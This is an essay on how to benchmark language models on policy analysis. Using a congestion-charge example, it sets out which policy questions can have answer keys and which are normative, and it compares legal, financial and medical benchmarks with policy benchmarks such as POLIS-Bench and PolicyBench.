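# Evaluating language models on policy analysis: why legal, financial and medical benchmarks do not transfer, and what can be scored without a single correct answer

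## What policy analysts do and how benchmarks score language models

Policy analysts advise governments, or people who hope to influence them, on what to do about public problems. They work in ministries, city halls, think tanks and campaign groups. They usually write memos that describe a problem, set out a few options and estimate the effects of each. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such a memo on request, but judging whether the memo is good is harder.

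*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an experiment that gives some idea of the difficulty. Researchers had a language model draft a strategy for reducing violent crime, had simulated stakeholders criticise the draft, had the model revise it, and repeated the cycle. They wanted recommendations that would satisfy many objectives at once rather than a single right answer. They found the result far more detailed and closer to the evidence than what a plain request produced, but still fit only to start a discussion. Another reader might have ranked the drafts differently. Benchmarks are meant to replace such impressions with a procedure that other people can repeat.

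### From task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. An evaluator sends every model the same tasks and collects the responses. A person, another model or, for the simplest formats, a short script then applies the scoring rule to each response. People usually quote the average score over all the tasks.

The simplest scoring rule compares a model's answers with an answer key, the set of answers that the benchmark treats as correct. In a multiple-choice test, the key is a list of letters, and a model that picks the listed letter on 820 of 1,000 questions scores 82 per cent. Marking takes no judgement because the test writers have already judged which answers to count as right.

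A letter or a memo will never match a key word for word. Benchmark designers can instead write a reference answer, a model answer with which the grader compares the response. Or they can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a response may meet or miss. Suppose the task is to write a letter telling a driver how to contest a parking fine. The rubric might give 5 points for the right deadline, 3 for the right address and 2 for plain wording, and take off 4 for an invented fee. The score is the sum of the points earned, divided by the most that a response could earn:

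score = (points for criteria met − penalties) ÷ (total of the positive points)

A plainly worded letter with the right deadline but no address scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. If it also includes an invented fee, it scores 0.3.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a language model as the grader, known as an LLM judge. The judge receives the task, the response and the reference answer or rubric, and returns either a verdict on each criterion or a single mark. This makes it practical to grade thousands of long answers, but it adds a new source of error because the judge may misread a response or give higher marks to a certain style.

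Before scoring can start, someone has to decide what a good response contains. This is easy for the parking letter, and few people will object to weighting the deadline above the address. But readers of a policy memo may disagree about precisely which criteria matter and how much weight each deserves. A model could then score well by agreeing with the people who wrote the rubric, which puts construct validity at risk, the degree to which a score measures the ability its designers claim to measure.

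### The steps of a policy analysis

Eugene Bardach's *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (2012) divides the job into eight steps: define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story to an audience. Bardach expects analysts to revise the problem definition, the options and the criteria as they learn more. Another textbook, Weimer and Vining's *Policy Analysis Concepts and Practice*, divides the work into problem analysis and solution analysis.

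He also separates two "plotlines" in any analysis. The analytic plotline consists of facts and disinterested projections of consequences. The evaluative plotline consists of value judgements about what is good or what ought to be done, which philosophers call normative claims. Bardach thinks open-minded and competent people can more or less agree on the analytic plotline, including what remains uncertain in it, but he does not expect them to agree on the evaluative one.

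For example, a city might be considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The council would spend the revenue on either road maintenance (option A) or bus fare subsidies (option B).

Defining a policy problem is partly factual and partly normative. Sensors can measure how fast traffic moves in the centre, but calling it "too slow" is a value judgment. Bardach often recommends the word "too" because it helps to frame a problem as a deficit or an excess. He also points out that people usually call something a problem because they think something is wrong with the world, and that there is no accepted way to resolve philosophical differences about what counts as wrong. A careless definition can also assume a solution. His example is "there is too little shelter for homeless families", which assumes that more shelter is the remedy, whereas "too many families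 are homeless" leaves the remedy open. Similarly, "the city charges too little for road space" assumes that the remedy is a higher charge.

Assembling evidence, such as traffic counts, bus timetables and the text of the draft by-law, is factual work. Listing the options is mostly factual too, though an analyst who leaves one out has in effect rejected it without saying so. The council has named A and B, but it could also do nothing or raise the price of parking. The analyst needs a base case to compare the other options against, and even "business as usual" requires choosing what to assume will stay the same.

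Values enter a policy analysis most directly through its criteria. The usual criterion is efficiency, which means maximising the sum of individuals' welfare as they themselves judge it. Analysts normally estimate that welfare from what people would pay for a benefit, and Bardach concedes that this gives people with less money less influence on the result. (Some analysts correct for this with distributional weights, multipliers that make a pound gained by one income group count for more or less than a pound gained by another.) Fairness is another criterion, and people can appeal to it on both sides of a proposal. Bardach recalls a plan to fund every driver's liability insurance from a surcharge on fuel. Some critics called it inequitable to poor drivers, who had been going without insurance. Others replied that uninsured drivers were already imposing costs on everybody else, including other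 poor people. Some criteria belong to the analytic plotline, such as whether a policy is legal, whether it could win enough political support, and whether it would still work if administered badly.

Projecting outcomes is factual, though uncertain, and Bardach calls it the hardest step. A forecast of how many drivers will switch to the bus next year can turn out right or wrong, even though no one can look up the answer now.

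Confronting the trade-offs mixes facts and values again. If one option does best on every criterion, there is no trade-off. Otherwise the analyst has to state how much of one benefit the city would give up for more of another. Bardach gives the example of a car safety standard that would cost $50 million a year and save an estimated 25 lives a year, or $2 million per life saved. Anyone who supports or opposes the standard is implicitly making a value judgment about whether preventing one death is worth at least $2 million.

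The final recommendation is also normative, because it depends on all the value judgements before it. Bardach allows the analyst to leave it out and instead clarify the trade-offs and let the client decide.

The client can affect how an analyst weighs conflicting criteria. One of Bardach's approaches is to let the political process set the weights, which in practice gives priority to the analyst's employer. In another, the analyst adjusts those weights on behalf of interests that politics tends to neglect, such as taxpayers, the poor or future generations. A language model answering an anonymous user has no employer whose priorities it could adopt unless the prompt supplies one, so an evaluator who scores its recommendation has to decide whose weights should count.

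### Good or bad, not true or false

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, described this difficulty in a famous 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They contrasted planning problems with those that scientists and engineers usually handle. When a chemist proposes a structure for a compound, other qualified people can check it against established criteria, and the answer is normally unambiguous. Rittel and Webber called planning problems "wicked" and listed ten properties of them. One is that solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Many parties have a right to judge a solution, but none has the authority to set the criteria for the others. Another property is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because any description of it already leans towards a certain kind of solution. There is also no final test of a solution, because its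 consequences continue for years.

This claim is about planning problems as wholes and does not apply to every task a planner performs. Finding the by-law's rule on motorcycles, for example, is not a wicked problem. Even when work can only be judged "good or bad", a memo that relies on an invented traffic count is bad by anyone's standards.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that informed people differ about good and bad because values themselves conflict. In a 1958 essay, which circulates under the title *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he called it a commonplace that neither political equality nor social justice is compatible with more than a modicum of individual liberty. He put it more strongly in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*: "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." For Berlin this was a conceptual truth, so better administration could not remove the conflict. He saw the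 conflicting values as real goods rather than matters of taste, so choosing between them may involve a loss that nothing makes up for. The part of his view that bears on benchmarks is value plurality, the existence of several defensible values that can conflict and have no agreed ranking. For example, a driver's freedom to use a public road and a poorer resident's access to the city centre are both worth something.

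Incommensurability differs from plurality, though people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to values that cannot be reduced to a common measure. Philosophers also test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a councillor cannot say whether plan A or plan B is better, and then one resurfaced street is added to A. If the plans had been exactly equal, the improved A would now be better. If the councillor fully understands the improvement and still has no preference, the plans were never equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls such options incommensurable. A single numerical scale cannot represent them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

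People may still be able to compare such things. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang rejects the assumption that one item must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and proposes a fourth relation called parity. Many comparisons also need no scale. A death plainly outweighs one driver's minute of delay, even though nobody has a unit for weighing lives against minutes. A grader can mark down an answer that gets this wrong, even if the choice between A and B remains unsettled.

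The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1989), quoted in Milan's *Producers of policy arguments*, compared the policy analyst to a lawyer rather than an engineer. In his view, the analyst's basic skills are probing assumptions, producing and evaluating evidence, drawing an argument from many sources and communicating it. Majone accepted that an analyst could prove one option right, but only in an artificially restricted setting. Everyone would have to agree on how to formulate the problem, no values or interests could conflict, the solution would have to carry itself out, and the analyst would need to know every consequence and everyone's present and future preferences. A test writer would have to stipulate much the same conditions to give a policy question an answer key.

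Fischer and Forester (1993), in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis and Planning*, collected essays that treat argument as central to every part of the policy process. The contributors add that policy arguments are always selective and that power relations shape their content. Gottweis and Fischer, in *The Argumentative Turn Revisited*, present that book as a move away from a dominant approach that treated policy as empirical problem-solving. The argumentative view is closer to the textbooks than this suggests. Levine, in *two models for analyzing policy*, summarises the textbook analyst as a professional who combines evidence, criteria and predictions into advice for an authority. That analyst still has to persuade the authority, and Bardach himself writes that policy analysis "is not just an exercise in truth-telling". The argumentative view still matters for scoring, because two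 memos can both recommend option B, one for good reasons and one for bad, and a grader who checks only the recommendation will give them the same mark.

### How much of the disagreement is about facts?

An economist might object that this overstates the role of values. Two councillors might disagree about whether the congestion charge is fair to poor residents because one believes that these residents drive into the centre and would pay, while the other believes that they take the bus and would gain. The councillors share the same value, and a survey of how poor residents travel could settle their disagreement. Bardach similarly argues that some seemingly irreducible conflicts of values are really technical disagreements about which policy is more likely to mitigate the problem.

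The objection holds for much political argument, which helps anyone building a benchmark because graders can check facts, but it does not hold in general. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. For each rule they estimated total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients would be. They could discard every rule that another rule beat on all of these measures. Among the remaining rules, reducing deaths or making access fairer always made another outcome worse, and the researchers left the choice to the policy community. Better simulation would make the estimates more accurate, but it would not settle how many additional deaths are acceptable in exchange for fairer access.

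Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. Wang describes this as a minority position and disagrees with it. A benchmark designer does not need to take sides, because a question can lack an agreed answer even when each councillor can compare all the options and has a settled ranking of them. Two councillors who accept the same forecast can still rank A and B in opposite orders if one cares more about the state of the roads and the other more about the cost of getting to work.

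Advisers can make more of their advice testable by stating its goal openly. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* recommends adding social goals to the advice as separate premises. "The city should choose B" then becomes "if the council's aim is to cut travel costs for its poorest residents, B does more than A", which evidence can support or refute. The council still has to choose the aim, and if it has several, someone has to weigh them.

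### The questions about the congestion charge

An analyst working for the city could expect requests like these.

| Question | Step | Factual or normative? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the draft by-law say about who pays, and when? | Evidence | Factual |
| Does the city have the legal power to levy the charge and reserve the revenue? | Criteria (legality) | Factual, though lawyers may differ |
| How many vehicles enter the centre on a weekday morning? | Evidence | Factual |
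| How far would traffic fall, and how much money would the charge raise? | Outcomes | Factual, but uncertain |
| How many more people would take the bus under option B? | Outcomes | Factual, but uncertain |
| Who would gain and who would lose under each option? | Outcomes | Factual, once someone has chosen which groups to look at |
| What positions do residents, shopkeepers and drivers take, and why? | Evidence | Factual, as a report of other people's views |
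| Is it fair to charge a care worker who has no bus to take? | Criteria | Normative |
| How much road maintenance should the city give up for cheaper fares? | Trade-offs | Normative |
| Should the revenue go to A or to B? | Decision | Normative, with factual premises |
| Should the city do it at all? | Decision | Normative, with factual premises |

In practice, one request includes several of these questions, and the answers depend on each other. If the traffic forecast is badly wrong, the recommendation that relies on it is poorly supported, whatever the writer thinks about fairness. A grader can mark the forecast down without taking sides between drivers and bus passengers.

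## What carries over from legal, financial and medical benchmarks

Researchers tested language models on law, finance and medicine before they paid much attention to policy, so anyone scoring memos about the congestion charge will probably look to those fields for methods. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a Chinese and English benchmark for government policy tasks, argues in its related-work section that existing benchmarks do not adequately cover argument, normative considerations and value plurality. It says evaluations in the three fields centre on "established rules, objective data, or scientific consensus" and mainly measure factual accuracy and precise prediction. Policy analysis also requires a model to set out competing ideological perspectives, weigh trade-offs, assess social impacts and recommend what to do.

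Nine months earlier, Turobov (2025) had made a similar argument in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, published on the website of Cambridge's Bennett School. Turobov argued that benchmarks cannot show how a model handles conflicting interests and value judgements, so ministers may conclude from a record score that a model is ready for political work when nobody has tested it on any. Turobov gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, a description and criticisms of Britain's Infected Blood Compensation Scheme, which pays people harmed by contaminated blood products, and told it to respond as a member of a high-level political committee. The model recommended rejecting the regulations and sending them back for revision, with a timetable, a budget allocation and an assessment of administrative capacity. Turobov called this "outside the realm of sensible political decision-making".

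Turobov's verdict may be right, but it is one reader's judgment of one response, and Turobov gave no scoring rule. Another reader, such as a treasury official, might think it sensible to ask for a budget first. Anthropic has also replaced the model several times since then.

The argument in POLIS-Bench has a different weakness, because Yang and colleagues compare legal, financial and medical benchmarks with the actual work of policy analysis. Lawyers argue too, investors weigh risk against return, and doctors advise patients who want different things. Perhaps test writers left those parts of the work out, in which case a policy test could leave them out as well. (Yang and colleagues took all their questions, and the evidence for the answers, from published policy documents.) Individual test items are better evidence of whether the fields differ or only the tests do.

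### Where the answer keys come from

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks from 36 data sources. Lawyers wrote or chose many of the tasks. In one, the model must decide which body of American law governs a contract. The prompt gives the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of goods, which are tangible, movable things, while the common law covers real estate and services. It then describes a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. The model scores a point if it answers "UCC" and nothing otherwise. Most of the tasks are about this simple in form, with 112 offering two possible answers and another 35 being multiple-choice.

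The answer key exists because legislatures and courts have the power to make the rule. Once they have made it, a bike legally counts as a good, regardless of what Alice thinks about commercial law.

Guha and colleagues also had models explain their answers to some tasks, and they marked each explanation separately for correctness and analysis. A correct explanation has no errors, such as a misstated rule. An explanation that only repeats the rule and states the right result is correct but contains no analysis. To pass on both, it must also include the inference that connects the rule to the result, which here is that a bike is a good.

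Newer models have replaced the first ones tested on LegalBench. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard for 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon was third with 88.30. A gap of 0.26 percentage points is little help in choosing between them.

*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines 36 financial datasets covering 24 tasks. In one item, the model receives an extract from a company's financial report and the question "What is the amount of total sales in 2019?" The key is the figure in the report, and the scoring rules include exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the key. In another task, the model reads past share prices and tweets and predicts whether a share's closing price will rise or fall on a certain date. The key is the actual price movement. In a third, the model labels a sentence from a central bank as hawkish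 (for tighter monetary policy), dovish (for looser policy) or neutral. The key is the dataset's label, which is more open to dispute than a sales figure because it depends on someone's reading of the sentence.

The models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 did well at extracting information but poorly at forecasting, even though the forecasting questions had definite answers. On one of the share-price datasets, four of the smaller models were right between 44 and 53 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

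Medical question sets mostly come from licensing exams. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such set, MedQA, with 12,723 questions in English. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on holiday, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The model has to pick the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia, and a model scores one point for choosing it.

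Because the patient is imaginary, the answer key rests on what doctors agree such findings usually mean, as recorded in textbooks, rather than on a laboratory result. Jin and colleagues had two medical experts check a sample of 100 English questions against 18 textbooks, and the experts found enough evidence to answer 88.

The best system in 2020 answered 36.7 per cent of MedQA's English questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. By April 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard was 96.52 per cent, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* entry also lists the questions as saturated, meaning models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

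Yang and colleagues describe these older benchmarks accurately, but the benchmarks look this way partly because their designers chose questions that fit the format. Guha and colleagues say they included only questions with objectively correct answers, and they warn that LegalBench does not help with legal questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". FinBen similarly contains a question about a company's sales in 2019 but none about whether the company treated its suppliers fairly.

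### Disagreement among judges, investors and doctors

Statutes and precedents do not settle every case, partly because many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that their wording does not fix exactly what they cover. If the draft by-law charges every "vehicle", lawyers could argue about whether an electric cargo bike is one.

Judges also disagree about how to read the law. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, collected 489 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 2005 and 2025, each with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The justices on each side had the same statutes and precedents but reached opposite conclusions. Three annotators with legal training read 220 of these opinions and recorded each opinion's position on fourteen questions of legal philosophy, such as whether a law's validity depends on morality or only on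 its source.

Any two annotators chose the same label about 69 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, chance alone would have produced about 41 per cent agreement, so κ = (0.69 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41), or roughly 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

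Zheng and colleagues also had ten models answer the central question in each of 110 cases. When the models were given no information about the judge, they sided with the Court about 91 per cent of the time on average. They may have remembered the rulings. Either way, a benchmark that used the Court's answers as its key would have scored the models very highly and counted every dissenting justice as wrong.

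The researchers avoided this by asking each model to predict how a particular judge would decide. They gave the model a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, drawn from the judge's past opinions, but withheld the name. Half the correct answers were the Court's and half the dissenters', so a model without the profile could only score 50 per cent. With the profile, the models averaged 62 per cent and the best reached 71. The question of how a judge with those views would decide has an answer even when the right decision is in dispute, so nobody had to rule on which justices were right.

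Some of these legal disputes are about values. Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, chose 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court on subjects such as assisted reproduction, same-sex parenthood and the end of life because they involved trade-offs between competing values. They had GPT-4 state its own position on each case, then used a second model to measure how close its arguments were to those of the applicants, the State and the Court. GPT-4 was closest to the applicants, who usually took the most progressive view, and it often overlooked the values on the other side. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this finding is mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it locates a model among three legal positions without treating the Court's as the correct one.

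Finance has a milder version of the problem. Xie and colleagues scored simulated share trading on several measures, including total return, return relative to risk, and the largest fall from a peak. If one strategy earns more over the year and another loses less in the worst month, a pensioner and a hedge fund could reasonably rank them differently, and market data would not show that either was mistaken.

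Scientific consensus in medicine also has gaps. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75 per cent concordance overall, but only 48 per cent on borderline abnormal samples. It also cites trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis in which agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, well below the Supreme Court annotators' agreement on legal philosophy.

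Treatment decisions can also involve conflicting values. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may be able to choose between surgery, which can leave him incontinent, and regular monitoring, which means living with an untreated cancer. Two men with identical test results can choose differently without either making a medical error. An exam question asking for the correct treatment would be a bad one if it left out what the patient cared about.

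### Expert rubrics for open answers

Newer benchmarks in these fields no longer depend on a single letter or number. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that the HealthBench rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians worked across 60 countries and that OpenAI set aside 1,000 of the harder conversations as a separate test. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

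OpenAI also had physicians decide whether responses met certain criteria, to see how closely the judge's verdicts matched theirs. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the combinations of response and criterion. Two physicians usually judged each combination, so most disagreements were one against one.

Physicians are therefore a rather inconsistent standard for a judge. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares the same verdicts using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights "met" and "not met" equally however often each occurs. The physicians scored 0.672 against one another, and Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.698 against the physicians.

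Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of work for law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones based on questions they or their clients would really ask. Some questions are about decisions, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate, or how to allocate funds. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, 19,356 in all, with weights from −10 to +10. A response can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Other criteria cover how well a response handles uncertainty, whether it is practical and whether it discloses risks.

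On the harder half of the tasks, the highest scores among the 20 models that Akyürek and colleagues tested were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. The results date from November 2025, when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement among their experts in two ways. An independent expert read each finished rubric and accepted or rejected every criterion, which produced 93.9 per cent agreement. Pairs of experts then graded the same responses to 101 tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. The experts nearly always accepted a criterion as fair, but they were less consistent about whether a response met it. Two of the three LLM judges agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605.

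The 93.9 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because approving someone else's list is easier than writing the same list independently, and a reviewer who only accepts or rejects criteria cannot show what the list has left out. The reviewers also came from the same professions as the writers. A think tank could write a rubric for congestion charging, have its own staff review it, and report an equally high figure.

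HealthBench and PRBench are good evidence against the broad form of the claim in POLIS-Bench. Evaluators in all three fields now score open-ended advice even though experts disagree. The medical criteria often use evaluative language themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort these criteria by type, and a majority of the models classed about 70 per cent as normative rather than factual or procedural. That figure is rough, since one model classed 71 per cent as normative and another 91 per cent.

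But the physicians' disagreements do not look much like political ones, because there is no sign of two groups of doctors who want different things from a medical answer. Which physician gave the verdict explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Including differences in how individual physicians apply a particular criterion would raise that share somewhat, but more than four fifths of the variation would still come from the particular case or from chance.

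Borgohain and Mariathas also compared three kinds of conversation. Physicians disagreed in 13.2 per cent of cases where the medicine was clear and nothing was missing, 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28 per cent where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. These categories account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the part they explain came from missing information. A test writer can supply that information, but more information would not settle the councillors' conflict between smooth roads and cheap buses.

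### Who is entitled to write the key

The best argument for treating policy differently concerns who has the authority to say what a competent answer contains. Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree from everyone who wrote legal tasks. For finance they required a master's degree, the CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. These credentials matter because they give someone that authority. If a lawyer says that a letter must mention the filing deadline, that criterion stands even if the client would rather leave the deadline out. Professions also enforce such standards on their members, for example through licensing boards and negligence suits.

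Policy analysts have comparable authority over part of their work. They can say that a memo counted the same revenue twice or that it lacks a base case, and a politician who disagrees is wrong. A transport economist also knows more than a shopkeeper about how drivers respond to prices, but not necessarily about how much the shopkeeper's lost trade should count against shorter journeys for everyone else. Rittel and Webber made the same point about planners.

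Elected bodies have authority over political ends. If the council votes for option B, then B is the city's policy in much the same way that a Supreme Court majority is the law, and an answer key can include the question "what did the council decide?" But the analyst writes the memo before the vote, and the result does not show that the councillors who voted for A had analysed the matter badly. The next council can reverse the decision without discovering any error.

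Governments also publish appraisal manuals, which can specify the value their analysts should put on an hour of travel time or a life saved. A benchmark could mark answers against such a manual. I think this is reasonable as long as the question names the manual, because the model then has to apply a stated standard. The score would measure skill at applying one government's values, and another government could choose different ones.

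A harder objection is that professional authority has limits in law and medicine too. A 1975 ruling in Bignotti and Camassa's set concerned whether the law should allow abortion to protect the mother's health. The judges had the power to decide the case, but people on either side of the issue did not have to accept that a law degree made the judges better at weighing the values involved. Similarly, a doctor cannot tell the man with prostate cancer how much incontinence should matter to him.

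Law, medicine and finance have an accepted way of dealing with many of these cases. A court's ruling binds the parties, a patient decides about his own body, and a financial adviser can ask the client how much loss is bearable. Someone's answer settles the matter for practical purposes, so a test writer can include that person's decision or preferences in the question. A congestion charge applies to everyone who drives into the city, including people who voted against it, so there is no single client whose preferences the test writer could use.

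The claim in POLIS-Bench is therefore too strong as a statement about whole fields. Law, finance, medicine and policy all involve both questions of fact and questions about which goals to pursue. A professional qualification gives no special standing on questions about goals. The claim is right about those questions, which are much more central to a policy memo than to a tax return or a diagnosis.

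### What to borrow for the congestion charge

An evaluator can take these methods from the older fields with little change:

- Retrieval. The model gets the draft by-law and has to find who pays, at what hours, and whether motorcycles are exempt. The by-law supplies the key, as contracts and statutes do in LegalBench.
- Faithfulness to a source. If the memo says that a survey found most shopkeepers opposed to the charge, the grader can open the survey and check.
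- Calculation. A £5 charge on 40,000 vehicles a day for 250 days raises £50 million before costs, and a memo that says £5 million is wrong. Exact match works here as well as it does for company sales.
- Forecasts with a date. If the city introduces the charge, traffic counts a year later will show how close the model's prediction came, just as the closing price does for a share.
- Separate marks for the conclusion and the reasoning. The analysis mark in LegalBench would catch a memo that recommends B but merely repeats the council's press release.
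- The rubric method. Yes-or-no criteria suit a policy memo perfectly well, for example "states how much road maintenance option B would give up".
- Enough context. The HealthBench splits are a reason to put the city, the budget, the client and the client's aims in the prompt, so that graders do not each imagine their own.

Other habits from these fields depend on a profession's authority, and the evaluator should leave them behind:

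- Turning expert opinion into a single key. Suppose 70 out of 100 transport economists prefer B. A grader can mark "most of these economists prefer B" as true. The same survey does not make "the city should choose B" the correct answer.
- Letting experts set the weights between ends. Eight points for efficiency and two for fairness is a political position, even when a well-qualified panel chose the numbers.
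- Treating agreement among graders as proof that the criteria are right. Ten graders who all drive to work may agree completely about the importance of road maintenance.

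## Separating policy tasks that have an answer key from those that do not

Once an evaluator has decided which methods to borrow, the first step in building the test is to sort the tasks by what could show an answer to be wrong, such as a document, a calculation or a later event. If nothing of this kind could, the task has no answer key, even if a panel of experts would be willing to write one.

### What could show an answer wrong

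Documents, such as the draft by-law for the congestion charge, are the easiest answer keys to use, but a grader can use them only to check claims about what they say. For example, a grader can use a report from the chamber of commerce to check whether a memo misquoted the chamber, but not whether shops in the centre will lose trade, because the chamber may be mistaken.

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) is a good example of how to test calculations. It uses 35 questions with validated answers, all based on the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. To answer, a model has to select the right records and apply survey weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. Models that could write and run code on the data did much better than models that could only reason. Dotter and Shao kept the reasoning-only condition mainly to check for leakage,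 since a model that gives the right figure without the data has probably seen that figure before.

An evaluator could similarly ask what share of low-income households in the outer districts own no car. The model should get the survey file and a way to run code, or the question mostly tests guessing. Dotter and Shao also included causal questions, and the models differed more on those. A causal estimate depends on the method as well as the arithmetic, so a causal question can have one right answer only if it specifies the method.

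Later events provide an answer key only for forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. The forecast that "between 30,000 and 34,000 vehicles will enter the centre on an average weekday in the first year" could turn out to be wrong, whereas "traffic will fall" would count as correct under almost any outcome.

Forecasts are also hard to score because the council can adopt only one option. If it spends the revenue on roads, nobody will ever observe how many people would have taken the bus with cheaper fares. That question is factual but has no answer key, so sorting tasks by answer key is different from sorting them by fact and value. The evaluator can instead ask about a city that did cut fares and hide the result, though the model may have read about it in training. Otherwise, graders can only assess the reasoning behind the forecast.

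The wording of a question is a poor guide to whether it has an answer key. "Should a driver who pays by post include the registration number?" can be answered from the by-law, even though it contains the word "should". "Is the charge too high?" looks like a question about a number, but it has no answer key.

Most real requests need to be split into parts first. "Recommend how to spend the revenue" involves the sum available and the number of low-income bus passengers, which can be calculated, the city's legal powers, which can be looked up in a document, and a choice. Stating an aim gives the choice an answer key only if the aim is precise. "Reduce travel costs for the poorest fifth of residents by as much as possible with £50 million" is precise enough to make the choice a calculation, but "Help the poor" is not.

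An easy way to check whether a task has been sorted correctly is to write down, before collecting any responses, what evidence would reduce a response's score to zero. The evaluator then shows this to two people who disagree about the charge. The task has an answer key if both accept that the evidence would settle the question, but not if one of them replies that it depends on what you care about.

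### The questions in the published tests

Several research groups have published benchmarks for policy work, and nearly all their questions have an answer key. For POLIS-Bench, Yang and colleagues collected policy texts from government websites and split the long ones, which gave them 500 texts in each language. They used a prompt template to generate three types of question about each text, and they marked the passage that contains the answer. The benchmark has 3,058 items.

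In the first type, a model has to find a provision and interpret it. In the second, compliance judgement, it has to work out the limits of a rule. One compliance item concerns a text that mentions "compliance requirements" without saying what they are. The right answer was that the text does not specify them, but two small models made some up, including a duty to protect data privacy. Such errors are worth testing for, because a council could waste months on a legal duty that an analyst invented.

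Yang and colleagues' printed example of the third type, solution generation, can be answered by looking it up, although this type seems furthest from a lookup task. The question is what measures technology companies must take to popularise science, and the answer is in Article 23 of the policy. The model does not have to invent an option or compare two, because the government has already published the solution.

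PolicyBench is larger. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLLM*, built it from 721 Chinese policies and 603 American ones, plus news coverage and official commentary. Its roughly 21,000 questions are divided into three levels:

- Memorisation (8,708 questions). One asks when a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the Philippines came into force. The key is 2 July. Questions about dates, numbers and articles make up more than a third of the whole benchmark.
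- Understanding (7,477 questions). These follow a framework from political science that explains policies by ideas, interests and institutions.
- Application (4,750 questions). These include calculations, procedures, decisions in a described scenario, and explanations of a policy's logic and values.

The answers to the understanding level's sample questions on interests and ideas are both in the documents, although the level sounds as if it might cover competing positions. The interests question is whether tribal entities can apply for a certain farming grant, and the key is "true". An analyst would also want to know who loses when tribal entities get the money. The ideas question is who a government project works with to open up environmental data, and the key is "cloud service providers".

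Even calculation questions need careful wording. One sample question describes a $2 million disaster-relief project with an 80 per cent federal share, whose cost rises by 1.91 per cent, and asks how much the local government pays. The answer key gives $7,640, which is a fifth of the increase. A model could reasonably read the question as printed to mean the local government's whole share and answer $407,640.

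Of the PolicyBench samples, the one closest to a conflict of values asks which part of the District of Columbia's housing strategy conflicts with Trump housing secretary Scott Turner's goal of reducing reliance on government aid. The correct answer, according to the key, is emergency rental assistance. Someone could object that this assistance prevents evictions, after which people would need far more aid. The model also only has to identify the conflict, not judge how many evictions would be acceptable for the sake of greater self-reliance.

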